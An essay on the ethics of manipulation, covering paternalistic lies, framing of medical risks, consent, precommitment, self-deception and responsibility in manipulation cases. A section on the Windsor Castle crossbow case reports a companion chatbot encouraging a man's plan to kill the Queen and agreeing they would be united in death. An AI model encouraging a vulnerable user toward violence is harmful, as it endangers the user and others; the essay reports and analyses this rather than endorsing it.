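If manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target, Irving did nothing wrong. More careful consequentialists would ask how he could be sure he was helping Tonya. She may know something he doesn't, for example that her partner has threatened to hurt her sister if she stays away. They might also worry about a rule that let people manipulate their friends out of bad relationships, since it is easy to mistake a dull partner for a harmful one. But if Irving had good grounds for thinking Tonya was in danger, they would find little wrong with what he did.

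Defenders of the autonomy explanation have to decide which of Tonya's decisions was really hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Irving may seem to support her autonomy, because she had already decided to leave. (The student whose teacher flattered her into a harder class had made no such decision.) But a decision isn't more autonomous just because it came first. If Tonya had decided in March to stay with her partner and wanted to leave in June, nobody would say Irving supported her autonomy by manipulating her into staying.

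A better argument is that Tonya has talked herself into going back. In *Self-Management*, Bovens (2021) discusses how people adjust their beliefs and tastes to make life more bearable, and warns that someone may adapt to an abusive spouse by telling herself that things will get better when she should be calling a lawyer. If this is how Tonya came to believe that her partner had changed, her decision in March expressed her own judgment better than her decision in June. In that case, Irving protected her autonomy over the year, though he still reduced it that evening by misinforming her.

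On Noggle's account, Irving caused one mistake to prevent a worse one. Tonya believed something false about her sister and felt guilty about it, and both are faults even if they kept her safe. Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which the encyclopedia quotes, depends more on the target's interests. Roughly, a manipulator makes someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is typically against her self-interest, or probably against it in this situation. Irving's lie was in Tonya's interest that evening, but being led by groundless guilt is typically bad for people, so he probably still counts as manipulating her.

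Moti Gorin identifies a different fault in his 2018 chapter on paternalistic manipulation. In a sentence the encyclopedia quotes, he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. Tonya had excellent reasons to stay away from her partner, but Irving's story didn't depend on them. It would have worked just as well if her partner had been a gentle man whom Irving disliked. By contrast, Irving could hardly have used the reminder about her wrist if nobody had broken it. Gorin's definition doesn't show that benevolent manipulation is wrong, but it helps to explain why it is risky even when the manipulator means well, since nothing about Irving's method would have stopped him if he had misjudged the partner.

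Renzo argues that even the kindest manipulator uses his target as a means. When I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, he says, I make your happiness my end, but I don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, and my end is that you reach your goal. This explains why Tonya might be annoyed with Irving when she learns the truth at Christmas, even if she is also grateful.

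Renzo's reply is incomplete. A friend who drives you to an exam because you would otherwise oversleep also has the end that you reach your goal, but he imposes nothing on you, presumably because you could tell him to go away. Irving lied *because* Tonya had told him what she was going to do, so her answer didn't count. If that is what "imposing" means, it matters a great deal whether Tonya would have wanted him to lie.

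Other explanations depend more on the details. Republicans would worry if Tonya began to consult Irving about everything, since she would be exchanging a controlling partner for a controlling friend. Gibert can object to the lie if Tonya had a right not to be misled. Suppose Irving had instead put on a film that finished too late for her to ring. Gibert could say that Irving infringed no right and did nothing wrong, while Renzo could still say that Irving arranged the evening to bypass her choice.

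Anyone who thinks it is regrettable to manipulate people even for their own good must also say when the benefit justifies it. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, point out that if manipulation is pro tanto wrong, a good outcome can justify it only if there is no less wrongful way to achieve that outcome. Their example is an Australian law of November 2011 that allowed shops to sell cigarettes only in plain olive green packets, because research had found that young people disliked the colour. They count this as manipulation because the colour of a packet is no reason to give up smoking. But they note that educating people about the risks does little on its own to lower smoking rates, and that banning tobacco isn't currently feasible and might be morally worse.

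Irving's position is less clear. He could have asked Tonya to wait until morning, or offered to stay the night. If either would probably have worked, he shouldn't have lied, even though the lie turned out well.

### The surgeon's percentages

A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, rather than that 10 per cent die, may also want only what is best for the patient. Suppose 200 patients need the operation, and 120 would agree to it after hearing the survival rate but only 90 after hearing the death rate. Then the wording determines what at least 30 of them decide, even though both rates convey the same fact.

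Philosophers disagree about whether nudges like this one manipulate. Many think it depends on how the nudge affects the mind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Even plain information can steer people, as when nutrition labels lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste.

On a trickery account, the answer may vary from patient to patient. A man who panics at the word "die" may see the risk more accurately if the surgeon talks about survival. Another may hear "90 per cent" and feel perfectly safe, so the same words make his judgment worse. The surgeon often won't know which kind of patient she is talking to.

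Some defenders of nudges reply that she has to say *something*, and even if she gives both figures, one must come first. A cafeteria manager likewise has to put some food at eye level. Since people can't avoid influencing each other in these ways, these defenders argue, it isn't manipulative to choose the influence deliberately.

The encyclopedia's answer is an example in which Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him out just as it closes. The fact that Jones had to bump into some people doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

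The crowded train would be no excuse even if Jones, like the surgeon, were trying to help someone rather than hurt a rival. Suppose he bumps a friend off the train to stop him buying a flat he can't afford. This is kinder, but the friend can still complain.

There is a better reply on the surgeon's behalf. Jones could have tried not to bump anyone, whereas she can't describe the risk in no way at all, and once she has read the research she can't help knowing what each wording tends to do. This is true, but she can still choose her words for some reason other than their effect on the decision. She could always give both figures in the same order, or use whichever form patients understand best. So the unavoidability of framing shows that she does no wrong merely by framing the risk. It doesn't show that she may pick the frame that gets the answer she wants. (Some philosophers accept that such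 nudges are manipulative and argue that they can be justified anyway.)

The surgeon also has a weaker case than Irving, because Tonya had already decided to leave, while the patient hasn't decided yet. He may prefer a fairly certain year at home to a one-in-ten chance of dying next week. The surgeon knows the odds better than he does, but she doesn't know how much he minds the risk. Sunstein warns about this kind of gap in knowledge when outsiders replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

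### Making people feel better

Sometimes the manipulator doesn't want the other person to do anything in particular. Greenspan gives the example of cheering up a depressed friend by drawing his attention to the good things in his life. A melancholy person may want to dwell on his misfortunes, so announcing the plan could spoil it. Greenspan, who jokingly suggests the name "maternalism" for this, thinks it is usually benign and falls within the "caretaking" authority we give to friends.

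She also considers a stricter view, on which manipulation is justified only if the person would endorse the method as well as the result. The friend probably would endorse both. If depression has made his life look worse than it is, he might even say that he now sees it more accurately, in which case, on Noggle's account, nobody manipulated him. But a man whose brother died last week may not want anyone to cheer him up. His grief fits what has happened, and he may feel insulted if his friends treat it as a mood to manage.

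Lies are harder to defend. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke describes police officers who tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, though they know that his death was painful and horrible. He also describes a doctor who hides the full extent of a patient's illness because she thinks the truth would make the patient severely depressed. Both lies are meant to spare someone distress, but the patient has decisions to make. She might want to change her treatment, or visit her son in Canada while she can still travel, and the lie deprives her of these choices without her knowing it.

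Renzo's account concerns our reasons for *action*, and the widow may have nothing to decide, so it applies less to the police than to the doctor. Someone who thinks mistakes are bad can still object that her belief is false. She may also feel betrayed if she hears the truth at the inquest, and wonder what else the police left out. The officers could perhaps have waited for her to ask how he died. Many people would not want to know, and a widow who doesn't ask has some control over what she hears.

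### "Make me feel guilty if I skip the gym"

Suppose that Tonya joins a gym and asks Irving to make her feel guilty if she skips it. One morning she stays in bed. Irving sends her a photograph of her new running shoes with the message "They miss you", and mentions how much she is paying each month. She feels guiltier than a missed gym session warrants, and goes.

This doesn't look like ordinary paternalism, because Tonya asked for Irving's help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, we treat someone paternalistically when our only justification is her own good *and* she would prefer us not to treat her that way. But philosophers could disagree about whether Tonya's request means that Irving isn't manipulating her, or that he is but does nothing wrong.

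*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives two examples that suggest how each answer might go. In one, a friend gives you an ornament you admired in his house, and you take it home. Because he agreed, you haven't stolen it. In the other, a seriously ill patient agrees to a risky operation. The surgeon still cuts him open, but his agreement makes it permissible.

On some definitions, consent can keep an influence from being manipulation, just as it can keep taking something from being theft. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing for manipulation by asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. Irving's message isn't deceptive, and it doesn't go against Tonya's will, at least if her will is what she said in January. Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" only for influence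 that disrespects autonomy, and they explain the disrespect as making someone's decision less rational "without his consent". On their view, Tonya's request plausibly means that Irving isn't manipulating her.

If manipulation is a method, Irving still manipulates Tonya when she asks him to, just as surgery is still surgery when the patient consents. On Noggle's account, Irving is trying to make Tonya feel guiltier than she should, even if the idea was hers. This seems closer to how people talk. Tonya might laugh and tell a friend that she had to ask Irving to manipulate her into exercising. Whether this counts as manipulation matters little here, since both answers allow Irving to send the photograph.

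Tonya's request removes most of the objections to what Irving does. She knows about the method and it works anyway, so he isn't relying on something she could not agree to. She chose it using her own knowledge of her habits, which answers the worry that outsiders know less. Her request also answers Renzo's objection, because Irving is serving an end that she set and asked him to serve. Only the objection that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad still applies, since her guilt is still excessive, though she might reasonably think this a minor drawback.

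Tonya's request doesn't permit everything. If she had said only that she wanted to get fit, she would have agreed to an aim, and Irving would have had no business making her feel guilty. Because she asked him to make her feel guilty, she also agreed to a method, but presumably only a mild version of it. He may mention the monthly fee, but he may not tell her that her mother is ashamed of her, or post her attendance record where her colleagues can see it. Like the negotiator in Parmer's reply to Gibert, she has given up one claim and kept others, including her claim to privacy. Parmer also quotes Gibert's demand that we say *against whom* someone has given up a claim. Tonya gave permission to Irving, not to the gym's marketing department or a coaching app.

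It is harder for her to agree to each separate act. If Irving has to ask her first whether he should make her feel guilty, she will say no and go back to sleep. So he has to rely on her agreement to the method, even on mornings she didn't foresee. If he learns that she has flu, the request plainly no longer applies, but other mornings will be less clear.

Suppose she writes back, "Stop it, I mean it." She may only be grumbling, which she asked Irving in January to ignore. She may also have hurt her knee, or decided that she hates the gym and would rather swim, and then he should stop. He can't easily tell which it is, and because he has permission he may be too ready to treat every objection as grumbling. They could agree on a word that she will use only if she wants to end the arrangement. Without one, he should probably stop when she says she means it, since she can renew the request at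 lunchtime and will have missed only one session.

### When the earlier self gives the orders

It is harder to say that Irving should stop when more is at stake. Suppose Tonya had told him in March, "If I ever want to go back to him, say whatever you have to." In June he tells her the lie about her sister. He can answer that she asked him to, and that he is holding her to her own goal rather than imposing his. But she would certainly have objected in June if she had known what he was doing.

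The usual model for such cases is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and, as he had instructed, tie him tighter when he begged for release. Philosophers call this precommitment. Jon Elster, whose 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* made the story famous among social scientists, held that we bind ourselves when we carry out one decision now to make it more likely that we will carry out another later. He thought that binding oneself had to set something going in the outside world, as asking a friend for help would, so he didn't count a private resolution.

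The crew should obey Ulysses's first order because he predicted that the Sirens' song would distort his judgment, he was right about how, and the distortion would end when the ship had passed. That he gave this order first is not enough of a reason. Suppose a man of 25 makes his friends promise never to let him become a lawyer, and at 40 he wants to study law. His friends should congratulate him, because he has merely learned more about himself.

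Tonya falls somewhere in between. In March she could foresee that she would be lonely and would tell herself that her partner had changed, but she couldn't foresee whether he really would. If he spent a year in treatment and apologised without asking her to come back, her request in March would be a much weaker guide to what Irving should do.

The crew control what Ulysses can do without interfering with his mind, whereas Irving changes what Tonya believes but leaves her free to pick up the phone. The rope restricts Ulysses more, but he can see it and agree to it in much greater detail. Tonya can't approve a particular lie in advance, because she would recognise it when she heard it. Her permission also makes it harder for Irving to tell her the truth. If her sister really did stop sleeping, Tonya would have good reason to think he was making it up.

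Tonya could have asked for honest help instead. *Responsibility of Self-Deceivers* argues that people can't control self-deception while it is happening, so learning from one episode isn't enough to prevent the next. It recommends precommitment and character building, indirect remedies that philosophers have proposed for weakness of will. Tonya could have written herself a letter in March about why she was leaving, and asked Irving to read it to her before she rang. The letter would have reminded her of her reasons, and she could still have decided that things had changed.

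Some people with bipolar disorder precommit to treatment. While they are well, they write an advance directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, asking to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse treatment then. Suppose a woman writes that her doctors should admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings. She has been through this twice and knows that the next time she will insist she has never felt better.

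Her directive matters a great deal because she knows the illness from experience. But her doctors may treat any disagreement as a symptom. She might refuse a drug during the episode because it made her seriously ill last month, which would be a good reason whatever her state of mind. So it makes sense for someone, preferably not the treating doctor, to check whether she can still make the decision before anyone relies on the directive.

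Now suppose she also wrote, "Tell me whatever gets me into the car." A nurse tells her they are going to the seaside and drives her to the hospital. This is gentler than having two men carry her out, and she authorised it. But she may arrive convinced the staff are her enemies. Once she is well, someone should ask her what she thinks of the seaside story, and if she hated it, the nurse shouldn't use it again. Whether the nurse had permission at the time depends on what she wrote and whether she was still able to withdraw it, not on her later answer.

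Even a clear request doesn't always make manipulation acceptable. Greenspan thinks the mutiny she imagines would violate Ulysses's autonomy even though he handed over the power himself. She adds that we probably couldn't live reasonably without sometimes letting people influence us in ways that aren't rational, but that a person who allows this in the wrong settings may lack self-respect. It is sensible for a patient to let a nurse trick her into hospital during an episode, but it would be worrying if she told her husband to trick her whenever they disagreed.

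### Setting the clock fast

People also seem to manipulate themselves, as when Tonya sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast. It is odd to think that this wrongs anyone. Even if Tonya owes herself the truth about the time, she can presumably release herself from that obligation, and she seems to do so by setting the clock fast.

Kant would not accept this argument. He thought we must respect humanity in ourselves as well as in others, so there are some claims we can't waive. One could also object that the Tonya who sets the clock at night imposes on the Tonya who wakes up tired, but the second Tonya benefits by catching the bus, and she can reset the clock whenever she likes. Self-manipulation is more troubling when it keeps someone in a bad situation. If Tonya tells herself every week that her partner is about to change, she may harm herself badly, but it is her partner who wrongs her.

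It is also puzzling that the clock works at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls this kind of problem the strategic paradox. To deceive herself, a person must know what she is doing, but that knowledge seems bound to make the trick fail.

One answer is that Tonya knows at one time that her clock is fast, and is deceived by it at another. The encyclopedia describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal behaviour and fakes a diary, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. Tonya is deceived much sooner. When she sees 7:10 on the clock, she gets out of bed before she is awake enough to subtract the extra minutes, and by then she may as well stay up.

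If she always remembers to subtract ten minutes, setting the clock fast doesn't help her. But suppose she asks a flatmate to set it between zero and ten minutes fast and not to tell her how much. Her bus leaves at 7:30 and the clock says 7:25. The real time is between 7:15 and 7:25, so she has at least five minutes but can't count on more, and she rightly hurries. This trick works even when she is wide awake and thinking clearly, because it gives her a reason to hurry without making her believe anything false.

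When people know they are being influenced, their feelings are easier to change than their beliefs. Tonya knows why Irving sent the photograph of her shoes, but she still feels guilty. Bovens says that people can often change their own tastes in a similar way. Someone who dislikes dry white wine can join her friends' wine tastings, hide her dislike, and may well come to like the wine, even though she knows that is her plan.

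Bovens finds beliefs more awkward. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to go to Mass and take holy water until belief followed. Bovens compares this with an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith ran in the 1950s. They gave people a boring task, then asked them to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those paid little for this were more likely to claim afterwards that they had enjoyed the task. Bovens thinks they noticed what they had said, couldn't explain it by the money, and concluded that they must have meant it.

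In his view the same thing happens to Pascal's churchgoer, except that the churchgoer chose it while the experimenters manipulated their subjects. If so, the two cases help to distinguish between explanations of why manipulation is wrong. People who care about respect or autonomy will object mainly to the experiment, because only the experimenters decided what would happen to someone else's mind. If the problem is bad reasoning, the churchgoer is no better off than the subjects, because going to Mass in order to believe in God provides no evidence that God exists.

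Bovens defends beliefs that help to make themselves true. For example, a person facing a challenge may do better if she believes she can succeed. *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a forum post about productivity, goes further and defends deliberately cultivating false beliefs when they are useful. This may work for a runner who persuades herself during a race that she isn't tired. But if she persuades herself that the pain in her ankle is nothing, she may keep running on a fracture because she no longer believes she has a reason to stop.

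## Can a manipulated person give valid consent or be blamed?

A runner who talks herself into ignoring an injured ankle has only herself to blame if it gets worse. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. We can blame Iago for this, but few people think his manipulation excuses Othello.

Othello also makes Iago his lieutenant, in the same speech in which he goes off to plan Desdemona's death. If the truth had come out the next morning, Iago could hardly have kept the post on the grounds that Othello gave it to him freely. Manipulation seems to invalidate the appointment without removing Othello's blame for the murder. This is puzzling, because if Othello was enough in control of himself to be guilty of murder, he would seem to have been enough in control to appoint a lieutenant.

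### What consent does

In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) describes consent as an act by which people change their rights and duties. A patient who agrees to an injection gives up her right not to be injected by that doctor. Two Monopoly players who agree to swap properties make a similar change within the game. If consent is invalid, the change doesn't take place, so a surgeon who relies on invalid consent operates without permission, even if she asked for it.

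Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp placed influences on a scale of control that runs from persuasion to coercion. They held that a decision is autonomous only if nobody else substantially controls it. Manipulation can fall anywhere on this scale, so only some of it invalidates consent. But as Mandava and Millum point out, Faden and Beauchamp gave no criteria for identifying which manipulation does.

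Mandava and Millum look to coercion for a criterion of when influence is controlling. A threat to splash someone's shoes is too minor to control anyone. They suggest that a threat is controlling when we would no longer hold the threatened person responsible for what she does, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative. We don't blame a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber, and we don't treat a signature at gunpoint as consent. On this test, at least where pressure is concerned, a person's consent is invalid exactly when she can't be blamed for what she does.

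Most manipulative pressure is much weaker than that. In one of Mandava and Millum's examples, a member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower, so she gives him money. Mandava and Millum think he wrongs her but that her consent is still valid, because she knows what she is giving and could simply leave.

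They also describe a Dr Khan, who needs patients for a drug trial. A colleague advises him to have a nurse show patients into his office, make them wait, and then ask them himself from behind his desk, in a white coat, because patients don't like saying no to doctors. If the passer-by's consent is valid, the patients' consent may be too. That is a little uncomfortable, since a sick person who relies on her doctor can't walk away as easily as someone in the street. But one could accept the test and still say that refusing wasn't a reasonable alternative for a patient who feared that her treatment would suffer.

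Deception can invalidate consent without any pressure. Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape and sells it to her for $100. On her first ride, the brakes don't work and the gears fall off. Anne agreed to buy a working bicycle, and Bill knew he wasn't selling her one. Mandava and Millum conclude that manipulation invalidates consent only when it deceives someone about facts that bear on the decision. If a friend invites you to an expensive restaurant and then pretends to have forgotten his wallet, he has tricked you into an awkward position, but you know what you are doing when you pay the bill.

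### Which manipulation defeats consent?

Consent is harder to judge when the manipulator isn't the person who receives it. Suppose Ed needs a kidney and his brother Leo is reluctant to give him one. Their mother tells Leo that nobody else in the family is a match, although she knows that a cousin is a match and has offered. She also tells Leo how brave he has always been. Leo agrees. The surgeon explains the operation accurately, and neither the surgeon nor Ed knows about the cousin.

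A rule that any manipulation defeats consent is too strict. The compliment about Leo's bravery would be enough to defeat consent under that rule. Relatives often cajole each other about operations, so the rule would also invalidate many patients' consent to surgery.

Whether manipulation made the difference to someone's decision doesn't seem to settle whether their consent is valid. Leo might have been so undecided that the compliment made the difference, but it would be odd to call his consent invalid for that reason if he understood everything else. A lie can also matter even if the person would have agreed without it. Suppose the surgeon had told Leo that the risk of a serious complication was one in 1,000 when it was one in 50. Leo might have agreed at one in 50, but nobody asked him to, and he could reasonably say he never accepted that risk.

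Another possibility is that manipulation defeats consent when it concerns something that matters to the person. This explains why the lie about the cousin seems worse than the compliment. However, people care about all sorts of things. Suppose a man who would never knowingly sell his car to a rival football fan sells it to one who pretends to support his team. He may feel cheated, but it is far from obvious that his consent to the sale was invalid. The buyer's claim to the car would be weaker if the seller had told him at the start that he would sell only to a fellow supporter.

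It may also matter whether the person receiving the consent did the manipulating or knew about it. Hyams gives a reason for thinking so. If the limits on valid consent existed only to protect people from bad decisions, the source of a mistake wouldn't matter, because Leo is equally likely to decide badly whoever misled him. But we tend to think that a deliberate lie invalidates consent but a person's own careless mistake doesn't. Hyams explains the difference by appealing to justice in what people gain and lose when rights are violated. That fits Iago, who got his promotion by wronging the man who gave it to him, whereas Leo's surgeon has wronged nobody.

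Still, the surgeon's innocence doesn't always make the consent valid. Suppose Leo's mother told him that a donated kidney grows back within a year, and the surgeon didn't think to mention that it doesn't. Then Leo hasn't agreed to live permanently with one kidney. Hyams holds that people must know what they are consenting to, unless their ignorance is their own fault. Leo doesn't know this, regardless of who misled him.

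So a mistake about what the surgeon will do plausibly invalidates Leo's consent, whatever caused it, but a mistake in his reasons for agreeing, such as the belief that there is no other donor, plausibly does so only if the surgeon caused the mistake, knew about it or should have known. In the original case the surgeon has permission to operate, and Leo's complaint is against his mother. But if a nurse hears about the cousin and tells the surgeon before the operation, the surgeon can't go ahead without speaking to Leo.

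### Plum, Sally and the reprogrammed mind

Mandava and Millum's test for pressure depends on when a person stops being responsible for what she does. Philosophers have mostly studied how manipulation affects responsibility by imagining global manipulation, rather than ordinary cases such as guilt trips. In global manipulation, somebody reprograms all or most of a person's mind, for example with a chip in the brain. Todd points out that we wouldn't naturally call the scientists who do this "manipulative", because they have no personal relationship with their victim and work on him as an engineer works the controls of a machine.

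These cases come from the debate about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our decisions. Compatibilists think people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true, as long as their decisions came from them in the right way. They might require, for instance, that a person responds to reasons and acts on desires she endorses. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff 2025) sets out a well-known challenge to compatibilism, Derk Pereboom's four-case argument. In all four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions.

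1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
3. Plum reasons this way because of a rigorous upbringing at home and in his community.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

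Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody would be if determinism were true. Some compatibilists give a "hard-line" reply, that Plum is responsible even when the neuroscientists press the button. Others give a "soft-line" reply, that one of the differences between the cases does matter.

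Buckareff gives a soft-line reply about the button. Suppose you intend to raise your arm, and a scientist who can read your intentions decides to send the right signals to your muscles. Your arm goes up as you intended, but it was up to the scientist whether it moved, so you didn't raise it. Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists come between Plum and his decision in a similar way, so Plum isn't even acting intentionally, let alone freely. He thinks the same would be true if they had left the job to a device they designed. Ordinary causes such as genes and weather don't put anyone else's will between a person and their decision, so determinism alone doesn't have this effect.

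This seems right about the arm but less convincing about Plum. The button makes him more selfish, and he then thinks it over and decides. Buckareff's argument also covers only the first case, so Pereboom could try starting from the second. But if Buckareff is right, at least some global manipulation is very different from what Iago did to Othello, since Othello certainly acts.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with Alfred Mele's story of Chuck and Sally, which raises the question of responsibility without relying on determinism. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was younger he had doubts about his cruelty and freely set out to get rid of them, and now he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up surprised that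 she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks about it, sees that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Sally and Chuck are very much alike when they kill, but many people would blame only Chuck.

One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. Another is that she was carrying out somebody else's will. De Marco and Cyr compare these "bypassing" and "manipulator-focused" views by changing the story.

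| Case | Do bypassing views excuse the person? | Do manipulator-focused views? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists give Sally a killer's values | Yes | Yes, at least partly |
| A freak electromagnetic storm does the same to Natalie | Yes | No, because nobody manipulated her |
| A goddess designs Ernie as a fertilised egg so that he will do a particular thing 30 years later | No, because he has no earlier values to bypass | Yes, at least partly |
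| The psychologists want Sally to kill George, but she kills another neighbour instead | Yes | Several versions struggle to |

Both kinds of view also need to account for mild manipulation. Suppose Carl has given up snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to eat one. He can always resist the urge, but he gives in about one time in 20. It is hard to believe that his responsibility for eating those snacks depends on where the urge came from. Defenders of bypassing views can answer that bypassing excuses people only when it changes them significantly. On one manipulator-focused view, by contrast, Carl is a little less to blame for eating a chocolate bar even if a friend openly suggested it.

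De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some implausible implication. They don't reject manipulator-focused views, but they find that a wider variety of cases favour bypassing views. The storm case is perhaps the clearest, because Natalie did nothing to bring about her new values and had no chance to reject them. It is difficult to see why she should be excused only if a manipulator had caused the change.

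### Two people to blame

Othello has little excuse on either kind of view. Iago misled him about the facts but didn't replace his values or remove his ability to think. Othello even questions Emilia, Desdemona's attendant, but doesn't believe her when she tells him the truth. On a manipulator-focused view, he might be slightly less blameworthy because he did what Iago wanted. But if he has any excuse, it seems to be that the evidence looked convincing, and he would have the same excuse if the evidence had arisen by coincidence.

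Global manipulation seems to take away all of a person's freedom and responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether everyday manipulation might take away some. If Sarah Buss and Todd Long are right that manipulated people still make their own choices, it isn't surprising that we usually hold them responsible for those choices.

Blaming Othello doesn't mean blaming Iago any less. Other philosophers have argued against the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount the two men have to share, and De Marco and Cyr don't think manipulator-focused views depend on it. Suppose two burglars carry off a safe that neither could have lifted alone. Each is responsible for the theft of the whole safe, and catching the second doesn't make the first any less guilty.

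A manipulated person may still have an excuse, depending on what the manipulator got her to believe. Suppose Irving falsely tells Tonya that a colleague has been stealing from the till, and she has good reason to trust him. If she reports the colleague, she does what an honest person would do with that information, and Irving is to blame for the result. If she slashes the colleague's tyres, they are both to blame, because she shouldn't do that even to a thief. Othello is also to blame for killing Desdemona, because he shouldn't have done so even if Iago's story had been true. If Iago had instead tricked him into giving her poison as medicine, Othello would have killed her without being guilty of murder.

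If some teenagers taunt a friend until he races another car through a village, they are to blame for goading him, but he is also to blame for racing, because he could have put up with the taunts.

### The crossbow at Windsor

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, where a chatbot he called Sarai encouraged him. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, and an English court sentenced him in 2023.

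In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge described some of the messages. When Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it agreed that they would be united in death. One of the psychiatrists who had treated him thought his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have strengthened his intentions.

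The judge, Hilliard, held that Chail's responsibility was "still significant". Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he was psychotic and months before he joined the chatbot app. He had also bought the crossbow in November. Hilliard accepted that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas, and treated his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot as a delusion. For the offence against the Queen, Hilliard reduced the sentence from six years and eight months to five years and six months for mental disorder, then reduced it further for the guilty plea. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. In total, he sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, with five more years on licence.

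This isn't a clear case of manipulation, since the chatbot mostly went along with a plan Chail already had. Earlier in December it had also told him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that he gave up his plan when he remembered this. Still, the judge's reasoning fits bypassing views better than manipulator-focused ones. Chail's illness counted in his favour although nobody had deliberately caused it, just as the storm counts in Natalie's favour. It also mattered that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he fell ill.

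### What the puzzle implies about autonomy

If manipulation destroyed autonomy, and people had to be autonomous to be blameworthy, Iago's manipulation would make Othello blameless for killing Desdemona. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy could reply that blame requires less autonomy than consent does. Drunkenness seems to support this. Hyams notes that people who choose to get drunk generally remain responsible for their crimes, but it is less clear that their consent is valid. A surgeon, for example, certainly shouldn't accept a very drunk patient's consent to an operation.

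But this doesn't explain the difference between Othello's two decisions. He made them in the same state of mind, and appointing a lieutenant surely doesn't take more self-control than deciding whether to kill one's wife. The decisions differ in what the other people involved are entitled to. Iago can't hold Othello to the appointment because he got it by lying. Desdemona has a right not to be killed, and nothing Iago told Othello could take it away. These entitlements explain both verdicts without assuming that Othello had lost his autonomy, so the fact that manipulation can invalidate consent is weak evidence that it destroys autonomy.

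Martin and Strudler could still make the more modest claim that Othello's mistake made the murder express his autonomy less, at least if the mistake wasn't his own fault, because he wanted a faithful wife and the wife he killed was faithful. But he also believed that an unfaithful wife deserved to die, and the murder fully expressed that belief.

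## What is wrong with manipulating whole populations?

A political campaign seldom cares which voters it sways, provided it sways enough of them, whereas Iago had to fool Othello in particular. Suppose that, without manipulation, 504,000 of a million voters would choose Adams and 496,000 would choose Brook. If Brook's campaign manipulates 4,001 of Adams's supporters into switching, Brook wins by 500,001 votes to 499,999, although the campaign changed only about 0.4 per cent of the votes. Even a misleading message that changes only one vote in 100 would be enough if it reached a little over 400,000 of Adams's supporters.

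The people who switched may have lost almost nothing. Benn and Lazar (2021) point out in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that a person's own vote is very unlikely to affect how things turn out for her. If the campaign had switched 5,000 votes, any one of those voters could have resisted and Brook would still have won.

### Adding up small wrongs

The campaign seems to have done something worse than commit 4,001 small wrongs. Suppose a soap company uses the same kind of trick to get 4,001 people to buy a brand that is no better or worse than their usual one. If only the small wrongs mattered, the company would have acted about as badly as the campaign, and hardly anyone would accept that. The 499,999 people who stuck with Adams also seem to have a complaint, though nobody manipulated them.

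One difference is that an election can have bigger consequences than a choice of soap, as it would if Brook went on to close the hospitals. But Adams's supporters would still object to how Brook won even if the two would have governed equally well.

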